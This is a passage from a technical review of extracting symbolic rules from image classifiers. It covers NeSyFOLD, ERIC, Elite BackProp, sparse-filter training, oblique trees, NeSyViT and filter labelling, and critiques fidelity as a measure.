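Together, these rules cover 88 bathrooms and 2 bedrooms. Only 12 bathrooms remain, so the algorithm turns to bedrooms next. Here the exception could be written into the main rule as "F54 and not F3". A separate symbol is useful when an exception has several conditions, several alternative rules or exceptions of its own.

The tail prevents a long list of rules that each cover only a handful of cases. On a data set about income, an older version of the algorithm produced nine rules. The first two covered 3,428 and 1,999 test cases, and none of the other seven covered more than two cases. FOLD-SE produced two rules for the same data.

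FOLD-SE also chooses literals with a variant of the Gini index instead of information gain. In tests on 18 tabular data sets, this change alone cut the average number of conditions in the older algorithm's rules from 38.9 to 18.8 and left average accuracy at 88%. The same change made almost no difference to decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not know why.

On average, FOLD-SE used 9.4 conditions on tabular data, while decision trees with the same accuracy had 649 nodes. This difference probably overstates FOLD-SE's advantage, because the trees seem to have had no size limit. On the income data, for instance, the tree had over 4,000 nodes and was less accurate than FOLD-SE's five conditions. FOLD-SE's short rules were sometimes less accurate than the trees. On a set of brain recordings, it was 67% accurate with 12 conditions, compared with 85% for a tree with 1,142 nodes.

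### Reading a rule and applying it

Padalkar and colleagues give this example of a NeSyFOLD rule, written here in the same notation as before:

class 2 ← ¬F3 ∧ F54 ∧ ¬ab1

The rule means "the image belongs to class 2 if filter 3 is not active, filter 54 is active and exception 1 does not apply". NeSyFOLD's labelling algorithm replaces the numbers with names, so the rule becomes "the image shows a bathroom if there is no bed, there is a bathtub and exception 1 does not apply". A separate rule, for ab1, defines the exception.

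The order of the rules also matters because they form a rule list, like those of CORELS. Each rule after the first therefore has an unwritten condition that none of the rules above it applied. A separate program, s(CASP), can list the facts and rules behind a prediction as a local explanation.

### The comparison with ERIC

Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC on six sets of scenes from Places and on 43 German traffic signs. They also tested NeSyFOLD on networks trained with Elite BackProp, the method from ERIC's developers that makes each class depend on fewer filters. Size is the total number of conditions, and the NeSyFOLD figures are averages over five runs:

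| Images | ERIC: fidelity | ERIC: size | NeSyFOLD: fidelity | NeSyFOLD: size | With Elite BackProp: fidelity | With Elite BackProp: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 0.89 | 52 | 0.93 | 28 | 0.93 | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 0.82 | 118 | 0.85 | 49 | 0.87 | 16 |
| Desert, forest, street | not reported | 127 | 0.94 | 26 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | not reported | 176 | 0.83 | 60 | 0.82 | 23 |
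| 5 kinds of room | 0.65 | 171 | 0.67 | 131 | 0.70 | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 0.39 | 208 | 0.46 | 131 | 0.49 | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.73 | 626 | 0.75 | 418 | 0.85 | 99 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 211 | 0.78 | 120 | 0.80 | 36 |

ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took ERIC's figures from its developers' papers. Those papers don't report fidelity for two of the road sets, so ERIC's mean fidelity of 0.70 covers five data sets, while NeSyFOLD's covers seven. On the five shared data sets, NeSyFOLD's mean is 0.73, or 0.77 with Elite BackProp. Plain NeSyFOLD's advantage shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 4.

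The two systems also started from different networks. For desert, driveway and highway, NeSyFOLD's network was 89% accurate and its rules were 79% accurate. ERIC lost less accuracy, 8.6 points compared with 10, so NeSyFOLD's rules were more accurate here only because its original network was better. For desert, forest and street, the losses were about equal, at 4.4 and 4 points.

The difference in size is more convincing because it appears on every data set. It comes mostly from using each filter fewer times, since the average number of different filters was similar (71 for ERIC and 63 for NeSyFOLD). The smaller rule sets would therefore save little work for someone who had to name every filter by hand.

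Neither system works well on the data set with ten kinds of room. Even the rules from NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp gave a different class from the network's on more than half the images. For this data set alone, Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. This probably explains why fidelity was 0.46, higher than the 0.23 in the paper on filter grouping.

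### Elite BackProp

Elite BackProp changes the network before rule learning begins. As Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021) describe in *Elite BackProp*, it takes these steps for every batch of training images:

1. Average each filter's feature map to get one number per image.
2. Add this number to a running total for the filter and the image's true class.
3. Rank the filters for each class by their totals. The K filters with the highest totals are the elite of that class.
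4. Add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, whenever a filter outside the elite is active on an image of the class.

The penalty is

R = Σ_i Σ_j w_jc a_ij

where a_ij is the average activation of filter j on image i, and c is the class of that image. The weight w_jc is 0 for elite filters. For any other filter, it is the filter's running total divided by the total of the lowest-ranked elite filter. Suppose four filters have totals of 100, 80, 40 and 8 for bedrooms, and K is 2. The first two pay nothing, the third has a weight of 40/80 = 0.5 and the last a weight of 0.1. The penalty is therefore heaviest for filters that almost made the elite, which are the ones most likely to turn up as extra conditions in the rules.

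A filter can belong to the elite of several classes, which encourages reuse. One filter in a network for road scenes originally responded to trees, roads and cyclists. After training with Elite BackProp, it responded only to trees, mostly in forest scenes but also in others.

Kasioumis and colleagues measured the effect by growing decision trees to predict the network's answers from its binarised filters. For three kinds of road scene, fidelity rose from 82% to 90%, and the number of different filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12. For six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 58% to 73%, and the number of filters fell from 54 to 26. The networks did not lose accuracy. The benefit shrank as K increased.

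A filter with weak activations might avoid much of the penalty and still influence the answer, because the next layer can compensate with larger weights. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend limiting those weights, but they did not do so in their experiments, to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

In NeSyFOLD, Elite BackProp reduced the size of the rule sets much more than it improved their fidelity. The largest gain in fidelity was on traffic signs, where results varied a good deal between runs (standard deviation 0.13).

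### Training filters to be nearly binary

Elite BackProp reduces the number of active filters, but their activations are still continuous when training ends, so binarisation still discards information. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, make binarisation part of the training. They decide in advance which filters should be on for each class:

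1. Assign K filters to each class, either at random or by choosing those with the highest total activation on its images. K is 5 for the smaller data sets and 20 for the ten kinds of room and the traffic signs.
2. Compute a threshold for each filter with the NeSyFOLD formula.
3. For each image, subtract the threshold from the filter's norm and apply the sigmoid function, s = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This gives a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when the norm equals the threshold.
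4. Set the target t to 1 if the filter belongs to the image's true class and to 0 otherwise.
5. Average the following loss over all images and filters: −[t log s + (1 − t) log(1 − s)].
6. Multiply this sparsity loss by 5 and add it to the usual classification loss.
7. After training, round every s to 0 or 1 and give the table to FOLD-SE-M.

Suppose a filter has a threshold of 6 and a norm of 8 on some image. Then s = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the filter belongs to the image's class and 2.13 if it does not. In the second case, training pushes the norm down. By the end of training, most values of s should be so close to 0 or 1 that rounding them changes little.

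Padalkar and colleagues tried five training strategies:

- **Late start:** train normally for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), choose the most active filters for each class, then train for another 50 epochs with both losses.
- **Most active filters:** choose them at the start, from a network already trained on ImageNet, and use both losses throughout.
- **Random filters:** use both losses throughout, but assign the filters to classes at random.
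- **Sparsity loss only:** assign the filters at random and switch off the classification loss.
- **No threshold:** use random filters and both losses, but skip the subtraction in step 3.

The table gives averages over the same seven data sets as before. The first row is NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp:

| Training | Network accuracy | Rule-set accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
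| Late start | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| Most active filters | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| Random filters | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Sparsity loss only | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
| No threshold | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

Random filters gave the best accuracy, 9 points above Elite BackProp, with a rule set less than half the size. The accuracy gap between the network and the rules fell from 12 points to 3. For ten kinds of room, the rules' accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. The baseline figures match those in the 2024 paper, which used a learning rate ten times lower, so the difference in settings may account for part of the improvement.

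Random filters worked better than carefully chosen ones. Padalkar and colleagues suggest this is because filters shaped by ordinary training are not the best starting point for the sparsity loss. Another reason may be that the carefully chosen filters overlap between classes. A filter that is very active on every image would rank highly for all classes, so its target would be 1 everywhere and it could not help tell the classes apart. Random choices of 5 filters out of 512 rarely overlap.

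Skipping the threshold failed because norms are never negative. Without the subtraction, s cannot fall below 0.5, so no filter can be clearly off. For ten kinds of room, this strategy produced rule sets with about one condition and 8% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing.

The targets depend only on the class, so a perfectly trained filter would detect the class "bathroom" rather than an object such as a bathtub. In the examples Padalkar and colleagues show, the filters still respond to particular objects, such as toilets and sinks in bathrooms or stoves and cabinets in kitchens. But the loss rewards a filter for responding to anything that reveals the class, so the convolutional layers may do more of the classification and leave less to the rules.

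### An explanation or a new classifier

The results for the sparsity loss alone show that a rule set can be accurate without matching the network it came from. The rules were 79% accurate, slightly better than those from Elite BackProp, and had fewer than half the conditions. But the network was only 26% accurate, which is what guessing would give on these data sets, and the rules agreed with it on 24% of images. For the 43 traffic signs, the rules were 90% accurate, the network was 3% accurate, and the two agreed on 3% of images.

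The network failed because nothing trained its dense layers to classify. The sparsity loss trained only the last convolutional layer and the layers before it, which learned useful features. FOLD-SE-M then built a good classifier from those features.

The rule set could classify images more accurately than the network only because it learned from the images' true classes. Rules learned from the network's answers would have copied its mistakes, with high fidelity and an accuracy near chance. Padalkar and colleagues describe the rule set as a stand-alone model. It is worthless as an explanation of this network, because it predicts the network's behaviour barely better than chance.

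The difference is easy to miss in less extreme cases, because a network and rules that are both accurate must agree on most images, whichever labels the rules were trained on. With random filters and two kinds of room, the network was 97% accurate and the rules 98%, so they had to agree on at least 95% of the images. A fidelity of 98% is therefore only weak evidence that the rules describe how the dense layers classify images.

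These experiments measure fidelity to the network after it has been retrained with the extra loss. Someone who wants to understand a network already in use, for example to investigate a wrong diagnosis, cannot explain a retrained one instead, because it may rely on different features even if it is just as accurate.

None of this is a defect for someone who wants a readable classifier. If the rule set makes the decisions, it describes the last step exactly, so its accuracy and the correctness of the filters' names matter, but its fidelity to the discarded dense layers no longer does. A readable last step can also be easier to change. Padalkar and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that a user could add a class without retraining by writing a rule such as "beach if there is sand and water", provided the network already has filters for both.

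### Trees that use weighted sums

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, train a decision tree on the network's own answers to imitate the network, but would use the true classes if they wanted the best possible classifier. They say the choice of labels usually matters little, because large networks classify nearly all of their training images correctly. The network trained only on the sparsity loss is an exception.

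Their trees replace the dense layers, as NeSyFOLD's rules do, but they do not binarise the filters. Each node computes a weighted sum of the activations z and sends the image left if

w · z + w₀ ≥ 0

and right otherwise. Such a tree is called oblique, because its boundaries can run at an angle to the axes instead of testing one activation at a time. Most of the weights w should be zero, to keep the tests short. The activations come from individual positions in the feature maps, so the tree also retains the positions that a norm discards.

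Standard algorithms build trees from the top down and never revisit a test. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use Tree Alternating Optimization, which starts from a complete tree and improves it repeatedly:

1. Take a node near the bottom and hold the rest of the tree fixed.
2. For each training image that reaches the node, find which branch currently leads to the correct answer.
3. Fit new weights that send the images to these branches, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
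4. Give each leaf the most common class among its images.
5. Move up to the root, then start again until the tree stops improving.

The penalty can reduce all the weights of a node to zero. The node then sends every image the same way, and the algorithm removes it.

If every node has the same penalty, the root tends to use many more activations than nodes near the leaves, because more images reach it and a better test there corrects more errors. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore multiply the penalty at each node by nᵅ, where n is the number of images that reach the node. Setting α = 0 keeps the penalty the same at every node, and α = 1 makes it proportional to n.

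They tested the method on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The best tree had 12 leaves for ten classes and an error of 11.7% on test images. It had 1,298 non-zero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the dense layers, whose error was about 1 percentage point lower. A conventional tree that tested one activation at a time had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%.

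The tree has few leaves, but each of its 11 tests uses between 32 and 219 of the 400 activations. One path that classifies a picture as a bag and not a sneaker goes through four tests with 445 weights in total. This description is much more compact than the dense layers, but it is too long to read aloud like a NeSyFOLD rule.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán make the tests easier to interpret by mapping the image areas that feed into them. The test that separates bags from sneakers relies mostly on the upper left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves a gap. Both the network and the tree misclassified one oddly shaped bag, which lacked this corner, as a sneaker. After the researchers drew in the corner, both classified it correctly.

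They also checked whether the tree describes the original network. They kept only the activations with non-zero weights in one of the tree's tests, set the rest to zero and passed the result through the original dense layers. The network could then recognise only certain classes, as the tree predicted. This is better evidence that the tree explains the network than similar accuracy is, because they changed the network's activations and observed the effect on its output. But it does not measure how often the tree and the network agree on ordinary images.

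### Rules for vision transformers

Vision transformers have no filters on which to base rules. Sawant and Krejčí consider convolutional networks better suited to rule extraction because their filters naturally detect local concepts. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. The final layer chooses the class using an additional list that collects information about the whole image.

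In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) describe NeSyViT, a system that replaces this final layer with a sparse concept layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron produces a number between 0 and 1. Training combines three losses.

The contrastive loss makes images of the same class produce similar lists of numbers. For image i, it is

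L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ)]

Here z_i is the layer's output for image i, scaled to length 1, and P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the same class. The first sum runs over P(i) and the second over every image in the batch except i. The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when z_i is closer to the outputs for images of its own class than to the rest.

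The entropy loss, −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z), is highest at z = 0.5, so minimizing it pushes each neuron's output towards 0 or 1. The sparsity loss is the average of all the outputs, so minimizing it keeps most of them near 0. After training, NeSyViT rounds the outputs to 0 or 1 and passes the resulting table to FOLD-SE-M.

On the same seven data sets, NeSyViT had a mean accuracy of 98%, compared with 93% for a standard vision transformer. When classifying ten kinds of room, it reached 94% and the standard model 76%. It was slightly worse only on traffic signs, at 98% against 99%. Its rule sets had an average of about 12 conditions, a third as many as those of NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp.

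Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity, and the original final layer is no longer there to imitate. NeSyViT is therefore a new classifier, not an explanation of the standard transformer. The comparison does not show that the rules caused the higher accuracy, because the standard model was trained without the contrastive loss, which groups the images by class before the rules are applied. Testing an ordinary final layer on the same retrained features would separate the effect of the rules from that of the loss.

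The rule sets are short partly because most of the classification is done before the rules are applied. They contain about one rule per class, with 43 rules and 51 conditions for the 43 traffic signs. A neuron that is on for one class and off for all others is almost a class label, so a rule that repeats its value does not explain how the transformer recognised the class.

For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, the whole program consists of three rules, here with shortened names for the neurons:

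1. bedroom ← bed
2. bathroom ← ¬kitchen-items
3. kitchen ← refrigerator

The rule for bathrooms makes sense only because the rules are applied in order. If there is no bed and there are no kitchen items, bathroom is the only class left. The program is 99% accurate on these three classes, but it needs no positive evidence of a bathroom and would presumably classify a garage as a bathroom too. The neuron labelled "bed" responds to beds, but the other two respond to a mixture of things, so their names are uncertain.

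## Giving the symbols in a rule a meaning

Rule-learning algorithms work with numbered filters, so a raw rule such as "class 2 if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not" doesn't show what either filter detects. A person or a second algorithm has to replace the numbers with words. These words don't affect the rule's predictions, so a wrong word lowers neither accuracy nor fidelity.

### Labelling by eye

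The simplest method is to look at the images that activate a filter most. Townsend and colleagues did this for ERIC, using ten images per filter. They extracted the rules first, so they had to interpret only the small share of the layer's filters that appear in them.

Some filters were easy to name. Besides the crowd filter, two others responded most strongly to streets, one to walls with little in front of them and the other to cars. Among the desert filters, one responded to cliffs or mountains and another to bends in the road. The network learned these finer distinctions even though it was trained with labels for only the three kinds of scene.

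The forest filters were harder to label. One seemed to respond to visible tree trunks and another to tree tops. Townsend and colleagues called filter 88 "grey" because some of its images had large grey regions. The images for filter 269 had little in common except something in the centre, which was a car in two, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. They named this filter "TreesMisc" as a placeholder and suggested that it might detect a regularity for which people have no word. A finished rule does not show that "TreesMisc" and "grey" are less certain labels than "crowd".

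Ten images are also a small and extreme sample, so a name based on them may not fit the other images on which the filter counts as active. If the literal is true for 40% of 12,000 training images, the top ten make up about 0.2% of those on which it is true.

Naming is much safer when there is a short list of possible meanings, which a filter in a scene classifier doesn't have. In an experiment in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a small convolutional network read the cells of a 3 × 3 board, where handwritten digits stood for X, O or a blank. After training, the researchers checked whether each of the network's three output units responded consistently to one of these symbols, and named the unit after that symbol.

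### NeSyFOLD's automatic labels

Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming with ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the annotated photographs through the network and compute the norm of every filter that appears in the rules.
2. For each filter, take the ten photographs with the largest norms.
3. Enlarge the filter's feature map to the size of the photograph and use it as a mask, so that only the area where the filter responds remains visible.
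4. For each concept in the photograph's annotations, compute the share of the visible area that it covers.
5. Add up these shares over the ten photographs and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
6. Name the filter after the concept with the highest score, together with any other concept whose score is within a fixed margin of it.

Suppose filter 12 scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, the label includes every concept that scores at least 0.4, so the filter becomes "cabinets1_door1". With a margin of 0.05, it would be just "cabinets1". The numbers in the labels distinguish filters with the same name. If another filter were already named "cabinets1", filter 12 would become "cabinets2_door1".

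Padalkar and colleagues call the score in step 4 "IoU", short for intersection over union, but it is not the usual measure of that name. If c is the area of the concept and V is the visible area, their score is

|c ∩ V| / |V|

while intersection over union is

|c ∩ V| / |c ∪ V|

The difference matters for large objects. Suppose the visible area has 1,000 pixels, of which 600 show part of a wall and 300 show a whole lamp. The whole wall covers 20,000 pixels of the photograph. NeSyFOLD scores the wall 0.6 and the lamp 0.3, so it names the filter "wall". The union of the wall and the visible area has 20,400 pixels, so the wall's intersection over union is only 0.03, while the lamp's is still 0.3. By this measure the filter would be named "lamp", which seems the better name because the visible area includes only 3% of the wall.

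NeSyFOLD's score is therefore biased towards whatever fills the background. In the appendix to a longer version of the paper, Padalkar and colleagues list the labelled rules from one run on each set of scenes. In the rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, 15 filters have "wall" in their names, and in those for deserts, driveways and highways, 21 have "road". Some of these filters may respond to walls and roads, but the score would produce many such names even if they did not.

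The method also needs images with outlined objects, which many fields lack. Padalkar and colleagues suggest generating the outlines with a segmentation model such as SegGPT, or having people outline the objects in only the ten images needed for each filter.

### The adherence test

To test the labels, Padalkar and colleagues used two rule sets for each of three sets of scenes, one with Elite BackProp and one without. They labelled these with margins from 0.05 to 0.2. For each test image that the rules classified correctly, they found the rule responsible and its active filters. They then masked the image with each filter's feature map and judged by hand whether the label fitted what remained visible. A label passed if any of its concepts was adequately visible.

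Adherence, the average share of labels that passed, rose with the margin. This was almost inevitable, because a wider margin adds concepts to a label and a label needs only one match to pass. The higher overall adherence of filters trained with Elite BackProp is more informative, because their labels contained fewer concepts. Padalkar and colleagues attribute it to these filters responding to smaller and more specific areas.

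The test is lenient in other ways too. The label "wall" would pass for many filters, since some wall is visible in most parts of an indoor photograph. Repeating the test with randomly assigned labels would show how often a label passes by chance. The test also leaves out misclassified images, where a misleading label might matter most. It leaves out inactive filters as well, so it does not measure how often a filter fails to activate when the object it is named after is present.

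### Network Dissection

NeSyFOLD's algorithm resembles an older method, *Network Dissection*, which labels filters without extracting rules. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several annotated image collections into one called Broden, with labels for 584 objects, 234 object parts and 468 scenes, as well as materials, textures and colours.

For each filter, the method chooses a threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the annotations, marks the area M above the threshold and compares this with the area L that shows a given concept:

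IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Both sums include all images with labels of the relevant kind, not just the ten strongest. The filter is named after the highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

This cutoff is low, and even the example filters that Bau and colleagues show on the project's website score only about 0.09 to 0.29. Scores are low partly because the marked area is so small. If the marked 0.5% of pixels fell entirely on a kind of object that covered 2% of all pixels, the score would still be only 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. A filter can therefore score low whether it responds only to the object or often responds to other things.

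Bau and colleagues checked the names with human raters, who saw 15 images with the filter's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. They included only filters for which raters had accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep network, 194 of 256 filters met this condition. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic names for these filters, compared with 91% of the human descriptions in a second round. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that filters detect there. The method can't choose a word outside its vocabulary. It called one filter "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

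In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters are the right units to name by replacing the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, so a network could classify equally well from them, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. If meaning were spread evenly over all possible mixtures, the number would have stayed about the same. The result supports using one literal per filter, although it doesn't show that each filter has only one meaning.

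Names from Network Dissection would not fit the literals in NeSyFOLD or ERIC perfectly. The names describe where a filter's strongest 0.5% of activations occur, but the literals depend on the norm of the whole feature map. A filter named "lamp" might exceed its norm threshold in a room with no lamp because of weak responses spread across the image.

### Filters with several meanings and concepts with several filters

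Most filters seem to people to respond to several, possibly unrelated things, according to Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They argue that intersection over union hides this, because it penalises a filter for every response outside the concept. A filter that detects both dogs and lamps gets a reduced score for each. They propose recall instead, which is the share of a concept's area that the filter marks:

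|M ∩ L| / |L|

The choice of measure can change a filter's name. For filter 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, the best match by intersection over union was "house", with a score of 0.098, followed by "shelter" and "building". The best match by recall was "bandstand", with a score of 0.631, followed by "pavilion" and "shed". Both lists fit the images that activate the filter most, but recall produces more specialised names. Recall also has the opposite weakness to NeSyFOLD's score, because a filter that was active everywhere would have perfect recall for every concept.

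Massidda and Bacciu also linked Broden's labels to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Since cats and dogs are both animals, the areas marked "cat" and "dog" together give an area for "animal", even if nobody annotated animals. This raised the number of object concepts from 672 to 1,177. A filter that responds to both cats and dogs can then have one accurate name instead of two partial ones, but a common category does not help when a filter responds to things as different as dogs and lamps.

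A concept can also be spread over several filters. In AlexNet, Massidda and Bacciu found 27 units that matched six related concepts, such as shirts, sweaters and trousers. When they switched off all 27, the network's top-five accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on clothing stores, 6 on gift shops and 5 on dressing rooms, but barely changed on most other scenes. This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because it shows that the network uses these units to recognise scenes with clothes in them. Switching off only the units that matched "jersey" reduced accuracy less, as expected when fewer units are removed.

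An alternative is to prevent the problem during training. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) modifies training so that each filter in a late layer represents one part of an object. The method needs no annotations of the parts, so someone still has to work out which part each filter represents. Like Elite BackProp, it can't help with a network that is already in use.

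### Labels from background knowledge and language models

Recent work replaces the fixed list of annotated objects with much larger vocabularies. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to name the 64 neurons in the last dense layer before the output of a network that sorted scenes into ten types. Fifty of these neurons were active on at least some images.

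- **Concept induction** takes the images that activate a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activate it to at most 20%. It then searches a hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the strongly activating images and not the others.
- **CLIP-Dissect** uses CLIP, a model that represents images and words in the same way so that it can measure how well they match. It chooses from the 20,000 most common English words.
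- **GPT-4**, an older language model, receives the names of the objects in both groups of images, but not the images themselves, and proposes what distinguishes the groups.

Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each label and ran the images through the network. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. Concept induction produced confirmed labels for 20 neurons, CLIP-Dissect for 8 and GPT-4 for 27.

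The methods often gave the same neuron different labels. Concept induction labelled neuron 1 "crosswalk", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "restaurants" and GPT-4 labelled it "street scene". The neuron was active on 89% of the crosswalk images and 92% of the street scenes, but only 32% of the restaurants. "Crosswalk" and "street scene" both passed the test, which doesn't show which label is better because most crosswalks are in streets.

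GPT-4's success is partly due to its broad labels. Many of them, such as "kitchen", "bathroom" and "living room", are also classes the network was trained to recognise. Such labels would produce rules like "kitchen if kitchen", which explain nothing. In a separate study, people found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from concept induction, but a label that is easy to understand may still be wrong.

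Confirmation also does not measure how often a neuron responds to other things. Concept induction labeled neuron 0 "building", and this label separated the two groups of images almost perfectly. Among the new images, the neuron was active on 89% of those found by searching for buildings, but also on 72% of the rest. The difference was not significant on a further set held back for a statistical test. The label looked more accurate on the original groups because they left out every image with an intermediate activation.

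The label "pillow" may fit a conjunction of two literals better than either literal alone. Neuron 3 was active on 98% of pillow images and 61% of other images, and neuron 50 was active on 99% of pillow images and 67% of others. Both were active together on 98% of pillow images but only 46% of others. Requiring each activation to exceed 20% of its maximum reduced the 46% to 10%, though a higher threshold also misses some pillows.

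*Concept-RuleNet* (2025) extracts concepts from the images first, then builds rules from those concepts. To make a prediction, it scores each concept in a rule. Its symbols are words from the start, so they don't need to be labelled afterwards, but the rules do not describe the filters of an existing network. Concept bottlenecks similarly avoid having to name symbols afterwards by training a network to predict named concepts before the class.

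### Faithful rules with the wrong words

Fidelity depends only on the truth values of the literals. If someone swapped the names "bed" and "bathtub" throughout a rule set, its predictions and fidelity would stay the same, but the explanation would be nonsense.

Something close to this happened in one of the labelled rule sets that Padalkar and colleagues print. For deserts, forests and streets, where NeSyFOLD's average fidelity is 0.94, the algorithm named 15 of the 18 filters "building". The rules include

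desert ← building5 ∧ ¬ab3

forest ← building8

Filter "building5" evidently helps to identify deserts, so it can hardly be a reliable detector of buildings. One possible cause of the misleading label is that ADE20K has only a few annotated images of each scene. If it has too few images of deserts, the ten photographs that activate a desert filter most strongly will include streets, where buildings fill much of the picture.

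With Elite BackProp, the rules for the same scenes use "building" for streets, "trees" for forests and "sky" for deserts. These labels make much more sense, although the average fidelity is slightly lower. But streets and forest roads also have sky above them, so the "sky" filter must respond to something more specific, such as an open horizon. Readers can easily miss this kind of mistake when the label is plausible, though they will notice it in a rule like "desert if building".

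Repeated names cause trouble even when each is roughly right. The rules for bathrooms and bedrooms include seven filters called "bed":

bedroom ← bed7 ∧ ¬ab1

ab1 ← ¬bed1 ∧ bathtub1 ∧ ¬bed5

In words, the room is a bedroom if it has a bed, unless it has a bathtub and no bed. This makes sense only if the filters labelled "bed" detect different things, perhaps pillows, headboards or blankets, but the labels do not show which.

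### What "not" means

A negated literal means only that the filter's norm is not above its threshold. Reading it as "there is no tree" assumes that the filter responds to every tree, which no one can tell from the ten images that activate it most strongly. ERIC's rules misclassified a photograph of a forest road as a desert because the literal "not tree tops" held for the filter even though the photograph showed tree tops.

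Labels with several concepts make negation stricter. In the adherence test, "cabinets1_door1" fits an image that shows cabinets or a door. Its negation must then mean that there are neither cabinets nor a door. Widening the margin makes the positive label easier to satisfy and the negated one harder. With Elite BackProp, the first rule for bathrooms and bedrooms is

bedroom ← ¬sink1_wall1_toilet1 ∧ ¬ab1 ∧ ¬ab2

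Taken literally, this requires a bedroom without a sink, a toilet or any walls. The filter probably responds to bathroom fixtures and the wall behind them, so "no bathroom fixtures" would be a better reading.

A name can also be more reliable when a neuron is active than when it is inactive, or the reverse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a crosswalk, and that the crosswalk neuron described above is active on 89% of these and 29% of the others. It is then active on 350 photographs, of which 89 show a crosswalk, so "crosswalk" is correct for only 25% of them. It is inactive on the other 650, of which only 11 show a crosswalk, so "no crosswalk" is correct for 98% of them. A filter that responds only to trees but misses many of them is more reliable when it is active, because there may still be a tree when it is inactive.

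## Testing whether the rules match the network

Researchers can test a rule set before anyone names its symbols, usually by measuring its fidelity, which is how often its outputs match the network's. Fidelity is easy to compute, but a useful rule and a useless one can have the same score. Even perfect agreement on ordinary images doesn't show that the rules depend on the same filters as the network.

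### Fidelity and the trivial baseline

For n test images x₁ to xₙ, let R(x) be the rules' answer and N(x) the network's. The fidelity is

F = (1/n) Σ_i [R(x_i) = N(x_i)]

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Accuracy has the same formula with the correct label in place of N(x). Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity as 1 minus the expected disagreement over the distribution of the data. A fidelity score therefore depends on a particular collection of images as well as on the rules and the network.

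Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 1,000 images. The trivial rule "never active" then has a fidelity of 95%. Another rule predicts "active" for 80 images, including 40 of the 50 on which the neuron is active. It misses 10 and gives 40 false alarms, so its fidelity is also 95%.

| Rule | Correct when the neuron is active | Correct when it is inactive | Fidelity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active | 0 of 50 (0%) | 950 of 950 (100%) | 95% | 0 |
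| Active on 80 images | 40 of 50 (80%) | 910 of 950 (96%) | 95% | 0.59 |

The separate scores for active and inactive images show the difference at once. A single number that also shows it is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (F − F_chance) / (1 − F_chance)

F_chance is the agreement expected if the rule predicted "active" just as often but at random. For the second rule it is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.878, which gives κ = (0.95 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.59. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests simple rules as stand-ins for models that make predictions from tables, and requires a kappa of at least 0.8. The second rule would fail this test despite its 95% fidelity.

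The same problem affects rules for classes. A rule set for 43 equally common traffic signs could miss one sign entirely and lose only 2.3 percentage points of fidelity.

### Where the disagreements fall

Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained VGG16 to classify photographs of faces as male or female, then used ERIC to extract rules with at most three literals. The network was 93.0% accurate. The rules were 87.3% accurate, and their fidelity to the network was 91.1%.

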